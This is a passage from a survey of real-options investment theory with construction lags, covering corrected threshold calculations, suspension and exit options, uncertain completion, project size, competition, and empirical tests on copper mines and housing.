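In Bar-Ilan and Strange's example, the entry cost and the yearly running cost are both 1, the exit cost is zero, the discount rate is 0.025 and the price has no tendency to grow. The net-present-value threshold is 1.025, enough to cover the running cost and 2.5 percent interest on the entry cost. A lag does not change this threshold, because the firm pays the entry cost on completion and expects the price then to be the same as today's.

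Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that with a six-year lag, the investment threshold fell as low as 0.960, at a σ² of only 0.016 (a σ of about 0.13). A firm following this rule would start building when the price was too low to cover even the running cost. Moderate uncertainty would have turned the waiting premium into a discount of 6 percent.

Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, showed that this was wrong. Calculating V₂ requires knowing how widely the price might spread during the lag. The logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of σ over one year and σ√6, almost two and a half times as large, over six years. Bar-Ilan and Strange had confused the two, and the error affected all their numerical results. According to Sødal, they already knew of the mistake and had suggested an erratum. Bar-Ilan's list of selected articles includes the 1996 paper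 but no erratum.

Sødal recalculated the example by a different method. He expressed the firm's value as a function of its entry and exit prices, then found the pair of prices that maximized it. The next table shows some of his results, with waiting premiums measured from 1.025.

| σ² | σ | Investment threshold, no lag | Waiting premium | Investment threshold, six-year lag | Waiting premium | Exit price, no lag | Exit price, six-year lag |
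|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.025 | 0% | 1.025 | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.243 | 21% | 1.146 | 12% | 0.834 | 0.793 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.312 | 28% | 1.151 | 12% | 0.795 | 0.736 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.405 | 37% | 1.145 | 12% | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.586 | 55% | 1.112 | 8.5% | 0.682 | 0.551 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.791 | 75% | 1.072 | 5% | 0.623 | 0.450 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.221 | 117% | 1.031 | 0.6% | 0.539 | 0.308 |
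| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.753 | 169% | 1.078 | 5% | 0.474 | 0.206 |

At the volatility where Bar-Ilan and Strange reported 0.960, the correct threshold is about 1.15. With a six-year lag, the threshold rises at first, falls once σ² passes about 0.02, reaches a low of 1.031 when σ² is 0.5, and then rises again. Even the low point is above 1.025, the threshold under certainty, so in this example no amount of uncertainty makes the firm start at a lower price than it would under certainty.

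The corrected figures still support a weaker form of the original claim. With a six-year lag, more uncertainty lowers the investment threshold over a wide range of volatility, but a firm is unlikely to notice much of this effect at ordinary levels. As σ doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the threshold stays within half a percent of 1.15, whereas without a lag it rises by 13 percent. The lag is more accurately described as making the threshold insensitive to ordinary uncertainty than as making uncertainty encourage investment. A lower threshold also doesn't guarantee an earlier start, because volatility affects how soon the price reaches it.

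The lag also lowers the exit price. A firm that closes a plant with a six-year lag gives up at least six years of sales if the price recovers, so it tolerates larger losses before closing. When σ² is 0.10, the firm stays open until the price falls to 0.551, compared with 0.682 if it could return immediately.

Even so, the firm often uses the exit option. When σ² is 0.10, Sødal's formulas imply a 30 percent chance that a firm starting at the threshold will close its plant on the day it is finished. When σ² is 0.5, the chance is 57 percent. The waiting premium almost disappears only in the second case, when the market is so volatile that the firm expects to abandon more than half of the plants it builds before they produce anything. The firm can afford this because building a plant costs no more than running one for a year.

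### What the lag does to the value of waiting

The waiting premium is harder to interpret here than in models without an exit option. The net-present-value threshold of 1.025 assumes that the firm will produce forever. A firm that had only one chance to enter, but could close permanently at any time, would enter at a much lower price, about 0.38 when σ² is 0.10 and there is no lag. It would lose money at first in the hope of a large price rise. The premium over 1.025 therefore combines the effects of the option to wait, which raises the price at which a firm should start, and the option to close, which lowers it.

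Measuring the value of waiting in money avoids this problem because it compares waiting with starting now, with the option to shut down included in both. With σ² again at 0.10, a price of 1.025 and no lag, waiting is worth more than entering at once by about 58 percent of the entry cost. With a six-year lag, solving the same equations gives a difference of only about 1.5 percent. A firm that followed the ordinary net-present-value rule would therefore lose a lot of money with no lag but very little with a six-year lag.

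This effect is much larger than in Majd and Pindyck's six-year example with committed construction, where the lag barely changed the value of waiting. The comparison isn't exact, because the projects differ in volatility and cost as well as in the right to close. But *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (Bar-Ilan, 2000) isolated the role of that right in a simple model where the price changes by random amounts instead of random percentages. In that model, the length of the lag had no effect on the best investment plan if the project could not be abandoned.

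Two later calculations support Sødal's corrected thresholds. The first is in the published version of his work, *Entry and exit decisions based on a discount factor approach* (2006), which includes investment lags. In the second, Al-Foraih and colleagues solved the model on a grid of prices and got results very close to his. Their example has an investment threshold of 1.14632 and an exit price of 0.793442. They give σ² as 0.1, but this must be a misprint for 0.01, since both prices match Sødal's results for 0.01 to three decimal places.

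The Manchester method also works for prices that tend to return to a long-run average, as many commodity prices do. When Al-Foraih and colleagues increased the lag from zero to ten years in such a model, both the investment threshold and the exit price fell only slightly. They attributed this to the price returning to its average before the plant was ready. That explanation is doubtful for their example, because they assumed that the price closes only about 1 percent of the gap to its average each year, so the gap would take about 70 years to halve. The result is therefore weak evidence about commodities whose prices return to their average within a few years.

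### When more uncertainty lowers the threshold

In the widget example, waiting saves about half the factory's cost and gives up about half a year's profit in the good case. A higher construction cost increases the saving, so a wider price swing is needed to justify starting at once. With the $50 swing, the firm should start immediately if the factory costs $30 but wait if it costs $60.

The same is true in the full model. Sødal found that, when σ² is 0.016, the lag must exceed 12 years before the investment threshold falls below 1.025. He thought such a long lag was unlikely for a plant that costs only one year's running expenses to set up. A more expensive plant would need an even longer lag, and an exit cost would also raise the threshold.

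To see how much construction costs matter, Sødal extended the model to a plant that the owner can mothball. The owner can leave it idle for a small yearly fee, restart it later without another long lag, or scrap it. In the main example, σ is 0.20, the discount rate is 0.05, mothballing costs a tenth as much as running the plant, and starting or restarting it costs one year's running expenses.

If construction also costs one year's running expenses, a six-year lag lowers the price at which a firm should start building from 1.598 to 1.259 and the waiting premium from 45 percent to 14 percent. The owner of a mothballed plant should wait to restart it until the price reaches 1.302. This is higher than the price at which a firm with no plant should start building, because that firm is paying to have a plant ready in case the price rises.

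If construction costs as much as twenty years of operation, the same lag lowers the threshold only from 3.662 to 3.601, and the premium from 79 to 76 percent. Shutting down saves too little of the total cost to make an early start attractive. Sødal reached a similar conclusion using Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's data on a medium-sized oil tanker, whose price is about nine times its annual operating cost. A realistic lag of three years lowers the tanker's investment threshold by 1.2 percent.

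For a ship, the lag has more influence on decisions after construction. An owner who scraps a tanker must wait years for another, so keeping the old one idle becomes more worthwhile. On the original figures, mothballing would stop being worthwhile if it cost 40 percent more than estimated. When Sødal included the three-year lag, that limit rose to 50 percent.

These examples don't show how long a lag must be before uncertainty can lower the threshold. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) changes the Bar-Ilan–Strange model so that it can be solved with formulas. More uncertainty always discourages investment if the lag is short enough, but the relationship has an inverse U shape if the lag is long enough. An earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, specifies that the inverse U describes the profit level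 needed to trigger investment, which first rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. Sødal's six-year figures follow the same pattern, then rise again at extreme volatility.

Maoz also found that the range over which uncertainty encourages investment widens as the lag gets longer or as profits become more convex. Profits are convex when a rise in the price helps the firm more than an equal fall hurts it. The exit option makes profits convex by limiting the damage from a fall. Volatility then raises average profits, and a firm with a long lag loses more of them by waiting. Being able to recover money from a project limits the loss in much the same way, which helps explain why Sarkar and Zhang found that the conventional results could fail for a sufficiently reversible project.

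A firm can face this kind of asymmetry even without an exit option. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a firm resembling an electric utility that has to meet growing but unpredictable demand. Its plants last forever, and it pays for them at the start of construction. It bears one cost for each unit of unused capacity and another for each unit of unmet demand. More volatile demand increases the risk of a shortage that the firm can't fix until a new plant is ready.

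When construction took one year, uncertainty delayed investment, which is the usual result. With an eight-year lag, uncertainty affected the timing much less, and for some plausible parameter values more uncertainty made investment slightly earlier. If the discount rate is zero and the lag exceeds a certain length, uncertainty provably has no effect on the utility's plan, so the utility should build as if it knew exactly how demand would grow.

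The utility's problem is simplified because only its total capacity matters, including plants still under construction. A plant ordered today can't operate until the lag is over, and by then everything already under construction will be finished. Bar-Ilan and colleagues noted that this would change if the utility could halt work partway, since it could no longer count every unfinished plant as future capacity.

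### Abandoning the project during the delay

Under one of the abandonment rules in Gauthier and Morellec's *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, a project goes ahead only if its value stays above a chosen level throughout the delay. If the value falls below that level, the delay starts over the next time the value rises above it. A company might follow such a rule if it needed several months to approve a project and wanted to be sure conditions remained favorable.

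Costeniuc, Schnetzer and Taschini (2008), in *Entry and Exit Decision Problem with Implementation Delay*, applied the rule to both investing and closing. Their example project has a cost of 1.7, a discount rate of 13 percent and average growth of 5 percent. Without a delay, the investment threshold rises from 2.83 to 5.32 as σ increases from 0.05 to 0.40. With a five-year delay before investing, it falls from 2.10 to 1.54. They took this to confirm Bar-Ilan and Strange's result that uncertainty hastens investment.

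Another explanation for these numbers is that, in this model, the five-year delay begins when the project's value reaches the threshold, and the investor pays only if the value then stays above it for the whole period. A project that passes this test will usually be worth considerably more by the payment date, especially if its value is volatile. Calculated from Costeniuc and colleagues' formulas, its expected value on that date is about 2.83 when σ is 0.05 and 5.34 when σ is 0.40, almost exactly the thresholds for investing without a delay.

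The investor therefore still requires a much more valuable project when uncertainty is high. The threshold falls only because a volatile project that stays above it for five years will probably have gained a lot of value.

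## Adjusting for uncertain completion dates, learning, project size and rivals

In the standard models, a lone investor has one project of fixed size, knows how long uninterrupted work will take and learns nothing about the project by doing it. Real builders miss completion dates, discover problems during construction, choose how much to build and worry about competitors. Some of these complications change the waiting premium, while others move the investment threshold only by changing the project's value.

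### Uncertain completion dates

*Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (Jeon, 2024) compares a project that takes a known time to build with one that takes the same time on average but may finish early or late. The investor pays the whole cost at the start and cannot stop. Jeon proves that the uncertain project has the lower investment threshold whenever the completion date doesn't depend on demand.

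Because of discounting, uncertainty about the completion date raises the expected present value of a project's revenue if the average date stays the same. Suppose a stream of revenue would be worth $100 if it began today, and each year of delay reduces its value by about 6 percent. If it begins in ten years, it is worth $55. If it is equally likely to begin in five years (worth $74) or fifteen (worth $41), it is worth $57 on average. The average is higher because finishing five years early adds $19, while finishing five years late subtracts only $14.

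In Jeon's main example, the discount rate is 8 percent, demand grows by 2 percent a year with a volatility of 0.30, and the project costs 3. With a ten-year lag, the investor should start when the project would earn 0.841 a year if the completion date is certain, and 0.738 if it is uncertain. The net-present-value threshold is 0.328 with a certain date and 0.288 with an uncertain one. Both thresholds are therefore 12 percent lower under uncertainty, and the waiting premium stays at 156 percent. They are lower because the uncertain project is worth more, equivalent to one with a certain lag of 7.8 years.

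The size of this effect depends on an extreme kind of uncertainty. Jeon assumes that an unfinished project has the same chance of finishing in the next year however long it has already taken. A project expected to take ten years then has a 10 percent chance of being ready within a year and a 14 percent chance of taking more than twenty. If the completion date instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, the threshold would fall by only 1.6 percent, and about three months of extra expected delay would cancel that. For a builder with an unreliable schedule, the first concern is therefore whether the average estimate is too optimistic. The result also assumes that lateness reduces a project's value only through discounting. If a project is useless after some deadline, an uncertain completion date can make it worth less.

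Regulation can also delay revenue. Jeon considers a temporary ban on sales, like the rules that have held back robotaxis and drone deliveries. An investor should never pay for an instant project during the ban, because the finished project would sit idle. If the project takes time to build, the work can go on during the ban. A ban that is certain to end before the work does has no effect on the decision. A building lag can even make the investor start sooner than they would with an instant project.

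*Optimal Investment and Abandonment Decisions for Projects with Construction Uncertainty* (Thijssen, 2022, *European Journal of Operational Research*) treats both construction progress and future income as random. The decision-maker chooses when to start the project, may abandon it partway and, once it is complete, decides whether to operate it. Thijssen applies the model to a real railway and finds that the line is not value for money and is unlikely to become so within a decade. The study also finds that the option to abandon construction can add a lot to a project's value and bring forward the start. This is consistent with Milne and Whalley's result for the option to suspend construction, but it is a different effect from Jeon's, whose model has an investor who can't abandon anything.

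### Learning by building

In Jeon's model, the investor knows the cost but not the completion date. Often the cost is uncertain too. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman showed in 1981 that learning about the cost can justify the early stages of a project even when the project's net present value is negative. According to *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, the investor in their model can stop midway, and each stage of work reduces both the expected cost of finishing and the uncertainty about that cost.

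In Pindyck's two-stage example, the first stage costs $1. There is then a 50 percent chance that the project is finished and a 50 percent chance that it needs a second stage costing $4. A finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a builder who had to finish would lose 20 cents on average. A builder who can stop will do so if the second stage is needed, because it costs more than the finished project is worth. The first $1 then buys a 50 percent chance of $2.80, for an expected gain of 40 cents.

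Pindyck's full model tracks K, the expected cost of finishing. The builder should keep working as long as K is below a cutoff, so a higher cutoff means a greater willingness to build. Technical uncertainty, about how much work the project needs, raises the cutoff, because only building can resolve it. With a zero interest rate, Pindyck's solution implies

K*/V = 1 + s²/(1 + s²)

where V is the known value of the finished project and s is the standard deviation of its total cost, as a fraction of expected cost. If s is 0.5, the project is worth starting even when its expected cost is 20 percent more than its value. If s is 0.25, the margin is only 6 percent.

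Uncertainty about input costs has the opposite effect. Wages, material prices and regulatory requirements change whether or not the builder is working, so the builder can wait for costs to fall. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year the cost will be either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Ignoring interest, building today gains 20 cents, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average.

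Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, its expected cost was $1,435, and construction was expected to take about ten years. The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have started building.

| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | No input-cost uncertainty | Input-cost volatility of 7% a year | Input-cost volatility of 20% a year |
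|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17% | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46% | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

With technical uncertainty alone, the average plant was worth building. Even modest input-cost uncertainty, most of which came from changing regulations, made it better to wait. At the higher volatility, utilities should have halted plants that were up to about 40 percent complete, which Pindyck thought justified some of the cancellations of the time. But the model may overstate the case for waiting, because its cutoffs assume no further upward trend in expected costs, which had been rising by about 11 percent a year. If utilities expected costs to keep rising, delay was more expensive than the model allows.

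The nuclear example also shows that a longer lag can have little effect on the case for waiting. With 17 percent technical uncertainty and 7 percent input-cost volatility, the cutoff is $1,397 for a five-year build, $1,260 for ten years and $1,154 for fifteen. The cutoff falls because a longer lag makes any plant less attractive, but in each case it is 18 to 20 percent below its level under certainty. The utility can suspend construction in this model, but with volatility this low, that option has little effect on when it should start.

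### Choosing the size of the project

An investor who can choose how much to build can respond to uncertainty by changing the timing or the size of the investment. Bar-Ilan and colleagues gave their electric utility this choice. Each plant costs $100 million plus $1,000 per kilowatt, so the utility saves money by building large plants occasionally. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year.

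They found that with a one-year lag, raising the yearly volatility of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts makes the utility start about a year later and build plants of 1,270 megawatts instead of 920. The larger plants partly make up for the late start. With an eight-year lag, higher volatility barely changes the timing or the plant size, because the risk of shortages offsets the risk of unused plants.

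The result about timing is more reliable than the result about size. Bar-Ilan and colleagues' formulas let demand fluctuate while the utility waits, but treat demand during construction as if it grew at its average rate. As a result, without discounting, the utility's calculated costs stop rising once the lag exceeds 0.8 years. In practice, a longer lag makes demand harder to forecast. With a volatility of 450 megawatts, a typical error in an eight-year forecast is about 1,270 megawatts, more than the output of a whole plant.

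When the case without discounting is solved again with demand random throughout, the utility waits only about two months longer to start than one that knows how demand will grow, but it builds plants of about 1,700 megawatts instead of 990. When forecasts are this poor, frequent small plants do little to keep capacity close to demand, so the utility saves on fixed costs by building fewer, larger ones. The proof that uncertainty has no effect on the utility's plan therefore fails, though a long lag still makes the starting date fairly insensitive to uncertainty.

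Aïd, Federico and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, derived a simpler rule for a planner who can add capacity in any amount. As in the utility's case, what matters is committed capacity, including plants still under construction. The planner should build just enough to keep it from falling below

forecast demand at completion − discounting deduction − precautionary deduction

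The discounting deduction accounts for the planner paying now for capacity that arrives later. The precautionary deduction accounts for uncertainty, which matters because the planner can add capacity but never remove it.

In their main example, demand is 10 gigawatts and grows by 3 percent a year, with a volatility of 0.06 and a discount rate of 8 percent. With a one-year lag, forecast demand is 10.3 gigawatts and the precautionary deduction is 0.54. With an eight-year lag, the figures are 12.7 and 0.66. The deduction is about 5 percent of the forecast in both cases, and doubling the volatility raises it to 16 percent whatever the lag.

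So in this model a long lag does not weaken the effect of uncertainty in percentage terms. The result differs from the utility model's because the cost of missing demand here rises with the square of the gap between capacity and demand. Larger forecast errors therefore add the same expected cost whatever capacity the planner chooses, and give no reason to build more or less.

When demand is moving towards a long-run level, a longer lag also makes that level matter more and today's demand matter less. Suppose demand is 10 gigawatts today but is moving quickly towards 20. At one of the speeds Aïd and colleagues consider, a planner with a one-year lag should plan for about 15.5 gigawatts, before the deductions. A planner with an eight-year lag should plan for almost the full 20 immediately, and today's demand hardly matters. The rule needs a fixed lag, because if a plant started later might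 finish first, the planner can't tell from the total under construction how much capacity will be ready on a given date.

### Rivals

A lone investor can wait without losing the project to anyone else. In a competitive industry, other firms will build if prices rise, which limits what any one firm can gain by waiting. Steven Grenadier studied this effect in equilibrium models, with perfect competition in 2000 and imperfect competition in 2002. Aïd and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that competition eliminates the value of waiting and so speeds up investment.

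In their own model with a building lag, many small firms that take prices as given together add capacity exactly when the planner would. Each new unit just breaks even on average, so no single firm requires a waiting premium. But a firm must include its rivals' future plants in its price forecast, because it would start too early if it simply projected today's price forward. The industry as a whole still holds back by the precautionary deduction of about 5 percent.

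When there are only two firms, the main danger for each is that the other will invest first. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) models two firms that can each make one irreversible investment. The second firm to invest can no longer be preempted, so it uses the ordinary threshold for its own payoff. The first can't wait for its best date, because its rival would invest just before then, so it has to invest as soon as leading becomes as good as following.

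Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, expected income growth is zero and income volatility is 0.20. A lone investor would require a waiting premium of 86 percent. If a second firm's arrival would leave each firm with half of what the first had earned alone, solving Mason and Weeds's equations gives the first firm a premium of about 26 percent, measured against a net-present-value threshold that ignores the rival.

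More uncertainty usually still makes the first firm wait for a higher income. With a volatility of 0.10, its premium in this example would be about 5 percent. Mason and Weeds found that the relationship can reverse if the second firm's arrival benefits the first, as when two shops draw more customers to a street. At a volatility of 0.02, the second firm would need to raise the first one's income by at most about 6 percent for this to happen, which they considered plausible. At a volatility of 0.20, the required increase might be as large as 46 percent. The reversal is therefore much less likely in ordinary markets than their example suggests.

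Their model has no building lag. Giving both firms the same fixed lag would not change the waiting premiums, just as it does not for a lone investor, provided that neither firm can stop building once it starts and each can see the other start.

In a research race, a firm may not know whether a rival has already won. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a series of investors trying to make a discovery that may be impossible. Each has one chance to invest, and everyone sees how much the others have invested. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, but results arrive only after a lag.

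Without the lag, everyone invests fully until repeated failure makes success too unlikely, then stops for good. With the lag, an investor must also consider whether a rival who invested recently has already succeeded without knowing it yet. In one example, the prize is worth 1, a full investment costs 0.2, and the lag is one period. If investors initially see a 40 percent chance that the discovery is possible, they invest fully for just under half a period. The risk that a rival has already succeeded is then so high that investment stops until the first results arrive. If these are all failures, investment resumes at 40 percent of its original rate, before another pause. Pauses take up about 52 percent of the time. If investors initially put the chance above about 58 percent, investment declines gradually without pauses.

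Each investor has only one chance to invest, so the value of waiting doesn't cause these pauses. When Klein and colleagues let investors choose when to invest, investment still came in bursts separated by pauses if the lag was long enough and the initial belief was above one half. In that case, competition reduced everyone's expected profit to zero. Pauses also occur if the length of the lag is uncertain, though there are fewer. They disappear if the cost of investing rises more than proportionally with the amount invested, because some investment is then always worthwhile.

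A single funding agency would spend the same total amount as the racing investors, and its spending would also rise and fall. But it would spread the work out better because it could wait for results before paying for attempts that might duplicate an earlier success.

### Choosing a model

The formula for committed construction is a good default, because its waiting premium doesn't depend on the lag. These questions show when to use something else:

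- Can the builder stop partway and avoid a large part of the cost? Use Milne and Whalley's method for the suspension option. If the owner can only close the finished project, use Sødal's corrected version of the Bar-Ilan–Strange model.
- Is the completion date uncertain? Check the average lag first, then average the discounted payoff over the possible dates, as Jeon does.
- Will the work itself reveal the cost? Use Pindyck's model, but only if the builder can act on bad news by stopping.
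- Can the investor choose the size? Count capacity under construction, and allow for forecast errors over the whole lag.
- Could someone else get there first? Use Mason and Weeds's model if firms can see each other's progress, and Klein and colleagues' if results arrive late, as they might in a race between AI developers.
- Is the investor averse to risks that no financial asset can offset? Delaney (2021), in *A Model of Investment under Uncertainty with Time to Build*, finds that greater risk aversion always delays the start, and that the best rate of spending then varies with the remaining cost instead of being all or nothing.

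## Checking the predictions against investment data

A company's yearly capital spending is easy to measure, but it is a poor test of these models because it combines spending on new projects, projects already under way and routine replacement. If spending falls when markets become volatile, the company may have put off new projects, slowed down existing ones, or both. A good test needs each project's start and finish dates. It also needs projects with different building lags, because the models disagree mainly about the effects of a lag.

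The next table gives the main predictions.

| What the builder can do | Effect of more volatility on starting | Effect of more volatility on work under way | Effect of a longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must finish, and can't close | Higher threshold | None | Waiting premium stays the same |
| Can suspend construction | Usually a higher threshold | More pauses and later completion | Waiting premium shrinks |
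| Can close the finished project | Threshold rises, then may fall | None until completion, then more closures | Threshold becomes less sensitive to volatility |

### Evidence that uncertainty delays new projects

In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Leahy and Whited (1996) studied a panel of American manufacturers and found that greater uncertainty reduced investment. They found no sign that uncertainty could raise investment by making the return on extra capital convex. Their data don't show whether the firms were delaying new projects or slowing old ones.

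Studies of how uncertainty affects investment often measure uncertainty by how much a firm's share price moves. Li and Sun, in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Investment*, identify two problems. The first is that a firm's investment can affect its share price, so cause and effect may run both ways. The second is that Tobin's Q, the usual measure of a firm's investment opportunities, is inaccurate. It compares the firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Earlier work often dealt with only one of these problems.

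*Firm-level Uncertainty and Frictions* (Stojanović and Bojović, 2025) comes closer to isolating new projects. It examines how volatile profits affected American firms over four decades. The firms that were investing most cut their investment rate more sharply than the others. This suggests that uncertainty acts largely on the decision to start something new, although it is still an inference from spending totals.

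Property developers provide more direct evidence. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, followed 1,214 condominium projects in Vancouver from 1979 to 1998. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility lowered the chance of starting a project by 13 percent, about as much as a 9 percent fall in real prices would. Project-specific risk caused less delay where a project had more potential competitors nearby, which fits the prediction that rivals reduce the value of waiting.

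### Inferring thresholds from Canadian copper mines

Nobody can observe an investment threshold directly. Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, inferred it from the timing of investments by Canadian copper mines. If a firm waits for several years and then invests in 1966, the 1966 copper price should roughly equal its threshold, and the prices in the earlier years should have been too low to trigger investment. They collected 60 large investments by 38 firms, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, with up to six years of waiting before each. Because the threshold can be inferred only when a firm invests, they applied a standard correction for selection.

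They then calculated the waiting premium that the theory implied at each date. It averaged between 43 and 100 percent, depending on how they treated risk. Firms' thresholds would rise in proportion to this premium if they followed the option rule, but would be unrelated to it if they followed the ordinary net-present-value rule. They rejected the net-present-value rule under all three treatments of risk, and the data were consistent with a proportional increase under two of them. The third used a simplifying assumption that they also rejected. In the *International Economic Review* version, Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001) again reported that the theory satisfactorily explained the size and timing of the investments.

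This is good evidence that mining firms require a premium, but weaker evidence about volatility. Harchaoui and Lasserre did not estimate the effect of volatility separately. They calculated the premium from volatility, interest rates and the trend in copper prices, so the last two could account for much of the fit. Their volatility estimates, which used every price since 1940, also ranged only from 11 to 16 percent.

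They ignored construction time and assumed that mines never shut down early. Leaving out the lag doesn't change the premium for a mine that has to finish construction, so their result cannot show whether a lag matters.

### American copper mines and the exit option

Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, found nearly the opposite for U.S. copper mines. They assembled a history of 340 mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. The average construction time in a government survey was about two years, so they assumed each firm had decided to build two years before its mine opened. They compared that year with the three years before it, when the firm could have started but didn't.

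Firms were more likely to start when copper prices had recently been volatile. One in four observations is a start because of how Marmer and Slade built the sample. Their estimates imply that increasing volatility by one standard deviation, about nine percentage points, raises the probability of a start from 25 percent to about 29 percent. A separate calculation suggests that the same increase lowers the investment threshold by about 11 percent of the average copper price. The direction of the effect was the same when they allowed for wars, cartels, new technology and price trends, or assumed a lag of one or three years.

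Marmer and Slade then fitted Bar-Ilan and Strange's model of a firm that can close its finished plant, using equations that F. L. Aguerrevere had corrected in 1998 for the same error that Sødal found. At the average estimated costs, the threshold rises with volatility and then falls. About 58 percent of the observations lie in the range where more volatility lowers the threshold.

The fitted model's cost estimates are a serious weakness. Marmer and Slade had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from the firms' decisions. The estimates imply that an owner who closed a mine could recover, on average, 97 percent of what it cost to build. That would make the investment almost fully reversible, whereas Harchaoui and Lasserre had assumed that Canadian mines were worth nothing at the end of their lives. Marmer and Slade call the 97 percent figure unrealistically high. They suggest that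 firms faced more volatility than the price data show, or could scale a project down during construction. The simpler comparison of starting dates is more convincing because it doesn't depend on these cost estimates.

Even that comparison leaves out projects that firms gave up because of uncertainty, since every mine in the sample eventually opened. Marmer and Slade note that Slade's 2015 study of yearly totals found that fewer copper mines opened when uncertainty was high. Volatility could speed up projects that are nearly ready while discouraging firms from planning others.

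The two copper studies also measure different things. Marmer and Slade used volatility over the previous three years, which ranged from almost zero to 41 percent, and looked only at new mines. Harchaoui and Lasserre used long-run volatility and included large expansions of existing mines. Both results may therefore be right, though they can't both apply to every copper firm and every kind of uncertainty.

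Marmer and Slade also cannot show that the lag caused the reversal, because they assumed the same lag for every mine. The earlier studies they survey offer a hint that lags matter. Uncertainty clearly discouraged refinery expansions and, in one of two studies, the drilling of oil wells. Results were mixed for the development of whole oil fields, which is slower. But uncertainty delayed the Vancouver condominiums even though they also took time to build. The studies also use different measures of volatility, so comparing them is a poor substitute for following fast and slow projects in the same market.

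The two-year lag would also be a bad guide to mining today. Marmer and Slade stopped at 1986 because environmental permits delayed many later projects. S&P Global (2024) found that mines in the United States took the second-longest time in the world to go from discovery to production.

### What happens to construction already under way

Houses provide the best evidence on the suspension option. *Time to build and the real-options channel of residential investment* (Oh and Yoon, 2020) studies the American housing boom and bust of the 2000s. Its data come from a census survey that records when builders started, finished and sold each house. Oh and Yoon (2017) describe the data more fully in a working paper.

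A single-family house normally took about six months to build. The average rose by a month between 2003 and 2006 and by another month between 2006 and 2009, but the two increases had different causes. During the boom, almost all houses took longer because builders were competing for scarce workers. During the bust, most houses took less time than before, while a small group took far longer. Among houses built for sale, almost all the very long delays were on houses that had no buyer when construction began. Builders who already had a buyer finished sooner in 2009 than in 2005.

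The suspension option predicts this. A builder with a signed buyer has little reason to wait for a better price, while one without a buyer may gain by pausing. Builders could also save a lot by stopping. A 2013 industry survey found that they had spent only 16 percent of construction costs by the time the foundation was complete.

To estimate how much uncertainty contributed, Oh and Yoon added random bottlenecks to Majd and Pindyck's model. Each month the simulated builder compares the value of spending with the value of waiting, so the missing condition that Milne and Whalley identified doesn't affect this version. Oh and Yoon then searched for the bottleneck rate and the volatility that best reproduced the actual spread of building times. Bottlenecks delay houses in general, while high volatility produces a few very long delays.

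The model also shows why volatility matters so much to the suspension option. In one example, when yearly volatility was 0.20, a builder at the last stage of construction would stop only if the price fell by nine times its typical monthly change. When volatility was 0.40, a fall of three times the typical change was enough.

In the published version, uncertainty rose by 21.6 percent between 2002 and 2009, and the model accounts for more than a third of the decline in residential investment. These numbers are less certain than the pattern of delays because Oh and Yoon inferred the increase in uncertainty from the same delays it is supposed to explain. The working paper put the increase from 2003 to 2009 at 38 percent, or a little over 20 percent after adjusting for building costs.

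Builders might also have paused because they couldn't find buyers or credit. Oh and Yoon tested the first possibility in a simulation, where weak demand mainly made builders more selective about starting. They addressed credit only by arguing that builders of single-family houses had probably arranged enough money in advance. Their data also exclude abandoned houses, so they show pauses but not the most extreme use of the right to stop.

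Six months is only part of the lag for a new housing development. In *Land development and frictions to housing supply over the business cycle*, Oh, Yang and Yoon (2024) found that preparing the land and building the houses takes about three years on average, with large differences between places. Those differences could allow a better test of how the length of a lag affects the response to uncertainty.

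A test has to separate project starts from completions because a lending shock can move them in opposite directions. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses data on factories, canals, airport terminals and other large projects in India, which took a median of two and a half years to complete. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced commercial banks to set aside more money for bad loans. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to the affected banks, firms' project starts fell by 7.5 percent and the rate at which they completed existing projects rose by 6 percent.

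In Fernandes and Rigato's study, firms sped up projects close to completion and slowed down those they had just begun. Fernandes and Rigato explain this by an increase in the firms' discount rates. A firm that badly needs income has a reason to hurry a project that is almost ready, but a project that will earn nothing for years becomes less attractive. Their model contains no risk, so this is not a test of the value of waiting. Still, total spending could have stayed almost level while firms sped up some projects and slowed down others.

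If firms partly choose how long construction takes, fast and slow projects are harder to compare, because a long building time may be a result of uncertainty instead of a reason for responding to it differently. A researcher would do better to compare planned building times. Average building times may hide these choices. For example, *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) cites data from Koeva in which American firms took about two years to install a facility, with no significant change over the business cycle.

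### Telling the suspension option from the exit option

None of these studies can show how much of the effect of a lag comes from the right to suspend construction and how much from the right to close the finished project. Marmer and Slade estimated the importance of the right to close, but they assumed that a mining firm had no flexibility until construction was over. Oh and Yoon estimated the importance of the right to suspend in a model where a builder could pause but would sell a finished house immediately.

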